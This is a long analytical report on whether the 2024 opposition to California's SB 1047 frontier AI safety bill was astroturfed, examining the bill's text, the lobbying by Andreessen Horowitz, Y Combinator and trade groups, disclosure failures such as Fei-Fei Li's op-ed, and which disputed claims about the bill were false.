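# The charge that opposition to California's SB 1047 was astroturfed

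## The bill and the accusation

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Before the veto, venture capital firms, startup founders, trade associations and several famous AI researchers publicly attacked the bill as a threat to startups and to open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). Some of the bill's supporters answered that investors had organised much of this outcry and were spreading falsehoods to feed it. At least one newsletter called the opposition an astroturf campaign.

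The charge raises three separate questions: whether investors organised the opposition, whether they hid their role, and whether they told the truth about the bill. Answering them starts with the bill's contents, which often differed from what either side's slogans suggested.

### What the bill required

Wiener had outside help drafting SB 1047, as is normal in Sacramento, where a bill's "sponsor" is usually an organisation that helps write and promote it. The bill had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of an AI safety nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group worried about concentration in the AI market; and Encode Justice, a youth movement.

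The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at market prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model became the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

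Developers also had duties towards "derivatives" of their models. These were unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned below the computing threshold but at a cost of more than $10 million.

The bill dealt with "critical harms," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

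Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a copy, with redactions for information such as trade secrets, and send one to the Attorney General. The shutdown duty covered only training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it did not apply to copies that other people ran on their own machines.

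Before releasing a model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests so that third parties could replicate them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. A senior executive would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

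The whistleblower section barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took their concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It protected warnings about any dangerous AI model, including models too small for the bill's other duties to apply.

The Attorney General would enforce these requirements through civil suits. A developer could be fined only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage, or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, so a developer just over the $100 million threshold risked about $10 million. The maximum rose to 30 percent for later violations. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, which did not require harm under the final text. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would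 consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how it compared with developers of similar models.

Other parts of the bill drew less criticism. It required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. It also called for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

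Critics in the spring were arguing with a rather different text, so any claim about what "the bill" did needs a date. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) summarises a draft with no $100 million cost floor. That draft covered any model that passed 10^26 operations or could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one that did. Developers had either to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they could exclude hazardous capabilities, or to adopt a set of safeguards, including a full shutdown capability that legislative staff themselves called a "kill switch". The cost floor was in place by June. In August, Wiener gave up the perjury clause and a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, as the marked-up versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show.

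### From February to September 2024

The bill met almost no resistance in recorded votes during its first five months. The committee votes and the May floor vote below come from the legislative tracker LegiScan's *Votes* (2024).

| Date (2024) | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee approves it | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
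| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee approves it | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–1 |
| Mid-August | Wiener amends it after industry criticism | |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the amended version | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Accounts of the final tallies differ by a vote or two. This report uses the Assembly figure from the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Of the 77 members who answered the roll that morning, 13 did not vote on SB 1047.

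In the Senate, votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine by the end of August, although the August text was milder. The increase is consistent with the campaign against the bill having persuaded some legislators, but vote counts don't show why they voted as they did. The bill still passed both houses by wide margins.

### What counts as astroturfing

Astroturfing means making a campaign that an interested party organises or pays for look like a spontaneous public movement. The term plays on "grassroots" and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Plenty of political activity is self-interested, expensive and well coordinated, but it is astroturfing only if it is disguised in this way.

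Open lobbying is the clearest case. When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered SB 1047 in April, its staff listed nine opponents, all business or industry associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Companies fund such associations to argue for their interests, and these did so under their own names. Wiener did not object to that. He told the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2024), for *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that there were "some excellent lobbyists on the bill" who tried to engage constructively.

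People with a stake in a law also organise themselves, and having a stake doesn't make their campaign fake. A founder who signs a letter because she thinks a law will sink her company is acting much like a tenant who turns up at a hearing on rents. The bill's supporters organised too. The April list had 41 organisations on their side, including the sponsors, several AI safety groups, some startups and an ironworkers' council. Garry Tan, the head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, looked at a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement much concerned with existential risk from AI, and wrote, "EA just doing EA things." If coordinating within a committed network were enough to count as astroturfing, both sides would have done it.

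The definition suggests three tests for any particular letter, website or petition:

- Who started it, and who paid for it?
- Did they disclose this, so that a legislator or an ordinary reader could tell who was behind it?
- Were the participants real, and did they hold the view themselves?

Most campaigns have an interested organiser, so the presence of one isn't enough to show astroturfing. The organiser must also have hidden its role, or the participants must have been invented, or paid or pushed into a view they didn't hold. Suppose a venture capital firm posts a form letter on its own website and asks founders to send it to their representatives, and those who agree with it do so. Legislators may fairly discount these letters, but the campaign is mobilisation rather than astroturf, because the firm's role is public and the senders mean what they sign. If the firm's name were removed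 from the website and the same sincere founders sent the same letter, a legislator's office would receive a few hundred messages that looked independent of one another, and the astroturf label would begin to fit.

Undisclosed financial ties are harder to classify. Someone who writes an article under her own name without mentioning that an interested firm has invested in her company misleads readers about her independence, but not about who is speaking. That is a failure of disclosure, though a smaller one than running a front group.

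None of these tests can show whether a campaign's claims are true, since a front group can be right about a bill and a firm can make false claims under its own name.

### Who made the charge, and in what words

*AI policy flame wars*, an issue of the political newsletter AI Political Pulse from the summer of 2024, before the Assembly vote, explicitly accused Andreessen Horowitz of astroturfing. Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is a venture capital firm with many AI investments that says it speaks for startups under the name "Little Tech". The newsletter reported that partners at the firm and their allies had attacked the bill in op-eds and on Twitter/X, and "kicked off an ..."

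The newsletter didn't define the term or point to any particular letter, website or payment. Its own account of how the anger began also fits the label poorly. It said a misleading post claiming that legislators were "fast tracking" the bill went viral and roused Silicon Valley's rank and file, who mostly stay out of politics, and that key players at a16z then led the opposition. Engineers reacting to a viral post aren't artificial opposition, even if they are misinformed. The newsletter also granted that some of the criticism was substantial and had led Wiener to change the bill.

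There seem to be few other explicit uses of the word about SB 1047. The more common accusation was that the opposition was coordinated and dishonest. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (The Nation, 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely called a16z's opposition the "most coordinated and intense" of any and wrote that its founders and partners had "brazenly lied about what the bill does." The alleged lies were in open letters and signed newspaper articles.

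Two of Lovely's complaints do concern disclosure. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, had published an op-ed against the bill in Fortune, and Lovely pointed out that readers weren't told a16z had recently backed her startup. He also objected that a16z, while championing "little tech", failed to mention its stakes in OpenAI and Facebook. The complaint about Li is fair under the second test, but it doesn't show that she was lending her name to someone else's opinion. The complaint about a16z is weaker, because Marc Andreessen's seat on Facebook's board was public knowledge. Lovely came nearest to the astroturf charge when he contrasted the opponents' talk of a "massive public outcry" with statewide polls that showed support for the bill.

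*Lies and deception*, an article on Lovely's Substack, makes much the same case in stronger language, accusing a16z of having "repeatedly peddled untruths". It adds that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and urged voters to lobby against the bill. The hire may be distasteful, but it is lobbying, whereas the three tests apply to activities like the appeal to voters.

Wiener complained about accuracy in a letter published on 1 July 2024, which responded to what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Y Combinator and a16z, as Goldman reported. Two weeks earlier, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had similarly written in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that the bill had generated "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception." The bill's sponsors talked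 about the opposition's motive and scale. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

The firm was open about its involvement. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener on 2 August in a letter that described its earlier statements as the firm's own "public comments" on the bill. Even Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, written from the supporters' side, called a16z's campaign "especially public-facing, confrontational". This counts against the claim that the firm hid its role, at least when it spoke for itself. It leaves open what happened when founders and members of the public signed letters and petitions that other people had written.

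## How the opposition was organised

### Who moved first

Trade associations opposed SB 1047 as soon as Wiener introduced it in February 2024, but for two months few people outside Sacramento paid attention. Startups joined the opposition later, and on 7 June Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that founders had grown vocal over the previous month. Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, also wrote that the bill drew little notice until objections "exploded across Twitter".

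The misleading viral post about "fast tracking" seems to have triggered the opposition. Brian Chau, who ran an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future, published it around the end of April, while the bill was still going through Senate committees. He then put together a kit for opponents of the bill. In his newsletter, From the New World, he made the case against it in a sentence, a paragraph and an essay, followed by a reading list. He published all this under his own name and openly called the Center for AI Safety "an extremist organization".

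Chris Lengerich, the founder of the startup Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law that he and others had talked to Wiener's office early on, and went public because they felt it wasn't taking their concerns seriously. On 29 April, in *Alternative to SB 1047*, Lengerich (2024) offered to draft open letters with researchers and suggested substitutes for the bill, such as requiring companies that deploy AI at scale to interoperate through open protocols. Followers of the "effective accelerationism" movement, who believe AI should be neither feared nor regulated, were also trying to rally engineers.

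a16z's podcast on the bill came out more than a month after Chau's post and Lengerich's offer. The firm may have been working behind the scenes before then, but neither Lovely nor AI Political Pulse offered evidence that it was. On the public record, a16z joined opposition that had already begun and greatly amplified it.

### Andreessen Horowitz's campaign

Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm, and Derrick Harris, an editor there, asked listeners to "read the bill and spread the word" in the podcast episode of 6 June, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024). An edited transcript, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), followed on 19 June. In it, Midha advised founders, engineers and anyone else who was worried to read the bill, phone their Assembly member to explain why to vote no, and post about it on Twitter, where he said many legislators do listen.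 He supplied arguments but no script. It is not known how many listeners called.

The firm published an open letter in late June, and Lovely also found its people making their case in the Financial Times and Fortune. The firm or its partners spoke under their own names each time, so this advocacy easily passes the disclosure test. A listener who phoned her Assembly member after hearing Midha was expressing her own view, even if he had persuaded her of it.

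The campaign website, reportedly called Stop SB 1047, is harder to judge. In his letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) complained of "letters, podcasts, social media posts, a website" without saying which of the two firms ran the site. At about the same time, Chau, who opposed the bill, told readers of From the New World that a16z had "published their opposition landing site". Neither man described the site's contents, so their accounts don't show whether it named a16z or gave visitors a ready-made message for their legislators. If it didn't name the firm, it failed the disclosure test, although Chau, an ally, was telling his subscribers whose site it was within weeks of the podcast.

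Ready-made messages wouldn't prove much either way, because the bill's supporters used them too. *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, a page on the supporters' campaign website, offered a petition and a phone script with blanks for the caller's name and town. *How to help pass crucial AI safety legislation with ten minutes*, on the same site, suggested that volunteers contact someone they knew, draft a custom letter for that person, and send them the PDF to pass on to the governor's office. The contact for letter-writing events had a Center for AI Safety email address. Ghostwriting of this kind is closer to astroturfing than anything Midha recommended, though the nominal author still had to agree to send the letter.

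The firm did not later play down its part either. In December, Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* that Martin Casado, another general partner, was tired of venture capitalists taking the lead in the regulation debate, which implies that they had been leading it.

### The Y Combinator letter

On 21 June Y Combinator publicly opposed the bill for the first time, in a letter to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. Gardiner and Korte (2024) first reported the letter in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, in Politico's California newsletter, and wrote that more than 140 founders had signed it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) later put the number at more than 130.

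Luther Lowe, YC's head of public policy, told Politico that the "grassroots letter" had "bubbled up from our community of founders" in less than 48 hours. Others gave YC a bigger role. The Markup reported that YC had circulated the letter, Lovely wrote that YC had organised it, and even Chau, who welcomed it, described the signers as "led by Y Combinator". None of them said who drafted it. Both accounts may be true, since founders could have asked for a letter that YC's policy staff then wrote and circulated. But "grassroots" is still an exaggeration, because YC's own head of public policy gave the letter to Politico.

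YC announced the letter as its own position, so both committee chairs knew who was behind it. This makes YC very different from a front group. A more serious worry is that some founders may have felt pressure to sign to stay on good terms with YC, since it funds them and many depend on its network. That is possible with any letter a funder circulates, but no signer seems to have publicly complained of pressure.

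Very few of the signers, and perhaps none, could have trained a covered model, which needed more than $100 million of computing power for its training alone. In a letter of 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) counted over 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised a total of $159 billion since 2020. That averages about $38 million per company to cover all expenses for more than four years, and a few very large companies raise the average.

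So most of these founders were objecting to duties that would have fallen on somebody else, but they did have an indirect stake. Many startups build their products on models that Meta and others give away, and opponents argued that the bill would make companies afraid to release them. Justified or not, a founder could sincerely have this worry even if she had no prospect of training a frontier model herself.

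Wiener had a different complaint, writing that YC was among the first organisations he had consulted in 2023 and that he was still waiting for its detailed feedback when the letter appeared. He nevertheless spoke to founders at YC in July.

### Trade associations and startup advocates

Chamber of Progress, which calls itself a "center-left tech industry policy coalition", launched an online petition against the bill in the same week as YC's letter. It also ran a campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, under its own name. The page argued that the bill favoured large companies over startups, that its standards were too vague to follow, that the perjury clause would drive developers out of the state, and that courts might strike the bill down as a restraint on speech. It openly listed a16z, TechNet, Context Fund and Chau's Alliance for the Future together as opponents, under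 "Industry Groups".

On 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, Chamber of Progress released a letter urging Newsom to veto the bill. Its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) described the signers as "a diverse coalition of tech and business organizations". The letter was clearly from organisations rather than ordinary Californians. The eight signers were Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. In the full text, which appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, the signers complained that amendments had reduced CalCompute, the public computing cluster, to a feasibility study.

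These associations obscure which of their members want what. Chamber of Progress said its corporate partners had no vote or veto over its positions, but its press release didn't name them. TechNet, whose members Lovely listed as including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. Google and Meta also sent critical letters of their own, but OpenAI took no public position until mid-August, months after TechNet had come out against the bill. Anthropic departed from TechNet's view, telling Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. A legislator reading a TechNet letter could tell that the industry objected, but not which companies had pressed for the objection and which had merely gone along. Lobbying has long worked this way and everyone in Sacramento knows it, so "astroturf" seems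 the wrong word, but the arrangement did let some companies stay quiet while their association fought the bill.

Two other groups claimed to speak for startups. Engine, a nonprofit based in Washington, wrote to Wiener on 6 August and claimed a "community of thousands" of startups (Engine, 2024). Only its policy director signed the letter, which did not name Engine's funders or any startup that had asked it to write. The letter meets the disclosure test for who was speaking but not for who was paying. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) was more open about its interest. In its August letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, it spoke for venture investors first and "the entrepreneurs they support" second. On 12 September, it asked Newsom to veto the bill.

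Some of these letters borrowed from one another. NVCA's August letter ended by warning of "a chilling effect on AI research and development in California" and of harm to "a field that holds immense promise" for medicine, science and growth. Much the same wording appears in a think tank coalition's letter, which R Street Institute had published in June. Allied groups often copy each other, and there is nothing sinister about it, but the number of letters may overstate how much independent thought went into them.

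### Counting opponents

In April, committee staff listed 41 supporters of the bill and nine opponents, but by the end of August the opponents outnumbered the supporters. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reported that more than 150 organisations and individuals had weighed in against the bill, and that a Senate analysis listed more than three opponents for every supporter.

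A tally like this counts each name once, so a trade association with hundreds of members gets the same single entry as a five-person startup. A company can also appear under its own name and again through two or three associations. The tally is a decent measure of how many interested parties wrote in, but it is a poor guide to what Californians thought.

Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that the venture capital industry had been able to activate a network of AI companies. The increase from nine opponents to more than 150 is consistent with that account. It is also consistent with a simpler one, that founders and companies that had never heard of the bill in April later learned of it and opposed it. Probably both happened. An organisation that registers its opposition under its own name is lobbying openly, even if someone else alerted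 it to the bill.

### The academics and the veto page

University of California academics published an open letter against the bill during the summer. Lovely complained that it echoed a16z's claim about the shutdown provision and open-source AI. But that claim was already widespread on Twitter, so its presence in the letter is weak evidence that the firm was involved.

Some academic opponents had commercial ties that their titles didn't reveal. The Markup introduced Ion Stoica as both a Berkeley professor and a cofounder of Databricks, an AI company. A separate *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto lists Stoica as its first signer, identified only as "Professor, UC Berkeley". Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, without mentioning that he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. People who followed AI knew about LeCun's job, but a member of the governor's staff might not have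 known about Stoica's tie to Databricks.

That veto page is the closest the campaign came to astroturf. It had a short letter, a form for adding one's name and a list of 228 signatures, last updated on 16 September, but it named no organiser. Its central sentence, about a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business, matches a16z's June open letter, as Goldman quoted it, for more than 25 words in a row. The page ended the sentence with "a leader" where the firm had written "what it is today".

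Someone at a16z may have written the page, or a sympathiser may have pasted in a sentence from a public letter. The matching text is consistent with both. Three people from a16z and its crypto arm signed, but they gave their affiliation, which would be odd if the firm were trying to hide. Chau, Lengerich and a policy director from Chamber of Progress also signed, so at least the organised opponents all knew about it.

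The signatures look real, though the list is a little padded. Four people appear twice, and removing the duplicates leaves 224. Six people from one startup, Kindo, fill nine entries, and some of them may have signed because their chief executive had. Twelve of the messages to the governor read only "This is a message from" followed by the signer's name, which is what a web form would produce if the signer left the comment box empty. The other messages are too uneven to be the work of a public relations firm. An engineer from Together AI said he wasn't dogmatic but thought the bill premature, while Kindo's chief executive accused Wiener, without evidence, of working with "foreign actors".

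The page had real participants, but it did not disclose that part of its text came from a16z, the bill's most prominent opponent. Newsom's office could reasonably have taken it for a spontaneous petition from researchers and founders. If anyone intended to deceive, the deception was small, because a16z's own people were on the list further down the page.

### Fei-Fei Li's op-ed

The most important disclosure failure was in an op-ed that Fei-Fei Li published under her own name in Fortune in early August. She argued, among other things, that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, but did not mention her a16z-backed startup, which was reportedly worth a billion dollars. Li co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, had been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, and is often called the "godmother of AI".

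Eight members of Congress then cited Li's op-ed in a letter urging Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also issued a statement calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune (2024) reported. Pelosi appealed to Li's reputation, describing her as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". According to a report that Astral Codex Ten quoted, neither the congressional letter nor Pelosi's statement mentioned a16z's investment. Lovely noted that OpenAI, in its own letter against the bill, then cited the opposition of Pelosi and the other representatives as a reason for a veto.

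By the end of this chain, politicians were presenting Li's view as an independent scientist's judgement, though her company had taken money from the bill's loudest opponent. They cited her for her authority, so readers needed to know about the money, and one sentence would have been enough to tell them. Bloomberg Law had made a similar disclosure in June, when it quoted Li and told readers that her Stanford institute received funding from companies including Google and IBM.

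Li had held her opinion since at least June. In that same Bloomberg Law article, she called the bill "troubling" and warned that it could concentrate AI in a few big companies. Many academics with no known link to the firm said much the same. The investment may not have affected her opinion, or it may have made her more willing to fight for it in public, and nothing on the record shows which. Either way, Li and Fortune's editors should have disclosed the investment to readers. The politicians who relied on her could also have asked about it, since Lovely had reported it in The Nation by 15 August, before Pelosi's statement.

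## The claims Wiener called false

Li warned that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, but Wiener had already disputed that claim and several others. In his letter of 1 July, Wiener accused YC and a16z of "highly inflammatory distortions" and answered their statements one by one. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, replied on 2 August that some of Wiener's own legal claims were "inconsistent with a plain reading" of the bill.

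Wiener and Ramaswamy were each right some of the time. A few of the statements Wiener called false were false, but others were disputed readings of unclear wording or predictions about where companies would go. Wiener wrote about the bill's 20 June version and Ramaswamy about its 3 July version, but the two versions were nearly identical on the points below.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which the Washington think tank published two days before the veto, offers a third reading. It is useful but not neutral, since it covers only misrepresentations by opponents and expresses regret that a late amendment reduced the bill's "protective power". It also wrongly states that under the final bill the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, which overlooks injunctions.

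### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

YC's letter falsely said that developers risked jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The June text required the chief technology officer of a covered developer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company had complied. The certificate had to describe the critical harms the model "may reasonably cause or enable" and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them. Perjury in California means stating something as true while knowing it is false, so an executive who sincerely but wrongly judged a model safe would not have committed it.

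The previous draft, of 5 June, doesn't support the claim either. It let developers skip most duties if they could rule out hazardous capabilities, and it expressly protected a company that claimed this exemption through a "good faith error", provided it reported the error and stopped operating the model. Wiener's amendments of 20 June deleted both the exemption and the protection. A company's lawyers might have wanted to keep the protection, but deleting it didn't make an honest mistake perjury.

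a16z had been more careful, saying the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". This was literally true, since lying in the certificate would have been a crime. Wiener objected that it was misleading, because few readers would guess that the crime in question was lying to the government. Ramaswamy's reply made matters worse by quoting the firm's warning as one about "startups and their founders", hardly any of whom would ever have had to file a certificate.

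Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, and he did not defend YC's sentence. He argued instead that the problem was what officers would have to swear to. Estimates of risk are judgement calls, he said, so an officer might face prosecution for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood." Lawyers would therefore tell companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates useless.

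The fear of prosecution was exaggerated. The text covered only harms the model might "reasonably" cause, and a prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer knew the statement was false. Brookings added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely. The prediction about padded certificates is more convincing, though it applies to almost any signed statement of risk. Ramaswamy was also wrong to say that companies would have to certify these risks before selling their products. The text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published in June required the first certificate within 30 days after release.

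### Whether the bill covered startups

Wiener told both firms that startups weren't covered. YC had claimed that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", such as Google's search algorithm. The bill did define artificial intelligence broadly, and Ramaswamy complained that it left words such as "outputs" and "influence" undefined. But its duties applied only to models that passed the thresholds for computing power and cost, so the bill did not cover ordinary software.

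Ramaswamy argued that early-stage startups "routinely" spend more than $100 million on training. He cited a news report on how much money startups had raised, but the bill's threshold applied to the computing cost of training a single model. A few very well-funded startups might have crossed it, so Wiener's "not startups" was slightly too absolute. The law firm Orrick (2024) was about right when its July summary described the bill's targets as those training "the most powerful and well-funded" models.

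His argument about fine-tuning was better. He wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and the 3 July text partly supports this. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the computing cost. Wiener's repeated statement that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million was therefore incomplete, although elsewhere in his letter he mentioned fine-tuning with "massive amounts of compute".

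Ramaswamy then overstated the law's reach, claiming that it would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way". He had noticed that the definition of a derivative set no minimum size. But the duties fell on "developers", defined in the text as those who trained a covered model from scratch or fine-tuned one past the computing threshold. Brookings likewise concluded that the firm had misconstrued the definition.

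The July text set the threshold for becoming a developer through fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching that threshold costs $30 million. A startup that spends $1 million on computing to fine-tune another company's covered model has therefore used a thirtieth of the computing that would make it a developer. It needs no safety protocol, auditor or shutdown capability, and nobody there has to sign anything under penalty of perjury. Its model is a derivative, and the duties concerning it belong to the company that trained the original.

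The July text did leave the startup exposed to falling prices. If computing became thirty times cheaper, the same $1 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations and make the startup a developer with the full set of duties. That would take about ten years at the rate Ramaswamy invoked, a doubling every two years. From 2027, the proposed Frontier Model Division could also have lowered the fine-tuning threshold by regulation. The August text removed both risks by adding a cost floor of $10 million, which the startup wouldn't reach however much computing its $1 million bought. Under that text, its model no longer met the definition of a fine-tuned derivative.

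Ramaswamy used the same trend to argue that the bill would soon catch many startups that trained their own models. He counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold was for fine-tuning. Companies had trained these three from scratch, and none reached the 10^26 operations that the bill required for such models. Cheaper computing would also have let a company do more training before reaching the $100 million floor, though more companies might still have crossed it as spending on AI grew.

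Startups did have reason to worry about access to other companies' models. The bill required the original developer to take precautions against critical harm from derivatives of its model, including those that strangers had fine-tuned with nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee's staff doubted that this was possible. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, begins to change a model's behaviour. A company that couldn't vouch for what others did with its model might have refused to let them fine-tune it, which would have hurt startups that had no duties under the bill.

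Wiener also understated the new liability for companies the bill did cover. He said the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs", but the June text also allowed suits over an imminent threat to public safety. Ramaswamy was right that court-ordered deletion of a model and fines tied to training costs went beyond existing law.

### The shutdown provision and open-source AI

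YC warned that the "kill switch" and safety testing requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development." Wiener answered that the shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The amendment had not made it clear, because the amended text defined a full shutdown as stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Ramaswamy pointed out that the condition about control applied only to the derivatives.

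His reading was possible, but it fitted badly with the rest of the text. An unmodified copy of a covered model counted as a derivative, so the shutdown duty didn't apply to a copy that a stranger had downloaded unless the developer controlled it. It would have been odd to exempt such copies and still require the developer to shut them down because each was also "a covered model". Committee staff had no doubt about the intention, and wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". Brookings, which rejected most of the opponents' claims, called this one "more ambiguous".

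The ambiguity came from the amendment meant to clarify the bill. The 5 June draft limited shutdowns to computers controlled by the developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster, with an exception for models released under standard licences. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was hard to interpret, and the committee replaced the whole definition with a shorter one that dropped the limit on "a covered model". Nine days after Ramaswamy identified the gap, Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, still told Representative Zoe Lofgren on 11 August that the bill was "clear" on the point.

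Ramaswamy's other objections to the shutdown provision were weaker. He said developers would have to build kill switches into all their models, because they couldn't know before training which ones the bill would cover. But a company about to spend $100 million on computing has a budget for it, and the bill relied on the developer's own reasonable estimate of the cost. He also compared kill switches to backdoors that hackers could exploit. The committee had said developers could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, which would leave no switch inside the model to attack.

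The bill would still have restricted some open-source releases. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and developers would have had to consider what others might do to a model after its release. Brookings noted that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company with a dangerous model could offer it through its own servers, where the safeguards stayed in place, but might be unable to publish it. Whether this amounted to a "de facto ban" depended on how dangerous future models turned out to be, so YC's claim was a forecast. The unqualified claim that developers would have to switch off copies on other people's machines was at best a strained reading of the July text.

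### Leaving California

YC wrote that "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written" and that this would give AI companies a massive incentive to leave. Wiener called this false because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever their headquarters were. Ramaswamy replied that the bill contained no such rule.

He was right about the wording. Neither the July text nor the final text limited the bill to companies that did business in California. YC was wrong about it, since nothing in the bill exempted companies outside the state. The bill defined a "developer" as any person who trained a covered model, and the definition did not mention location.

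A court would have had to supply the bill's geographic limits. Ramaswamy presumed, as courts generally do, that a state's laws stop at its borders, and concluded that developers could escape the bill by leaving California. The state could have answered that offering a model to Californians is conduct inside California, which is more or less what Wiener had in mind. Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened commerce between states. Lawyers often offer inconsistent arguments as alternatives, but the more easily a company could escape the bill by moving to Texas, the less the bill would have burdened companies there.

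The claim that companies would leave California was a forecast, and the veto left it untested. Wiener pointed to California's privacy law, which had not caused a mass departure from Silicon Valley. Ramaswamy cited figures showing that San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, before the bill existed. He also mentioned that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from the European Union because of its rules. That example supports Wiener's side at least as well, because the EU's rules applied to both companies even though they were based elsewhere. It suggests that California might have lost access to some products, which is different from losing the companies.

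### Proving that a model is safe

According to Lovely, a16z also said that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous capabilities in the bill. Wiener did not address this claim in his July letter. His closest response was in his letter to Lofgren, where he said that developers who found a dangerous capability had to take "reasonable steps" to reduce the risk.

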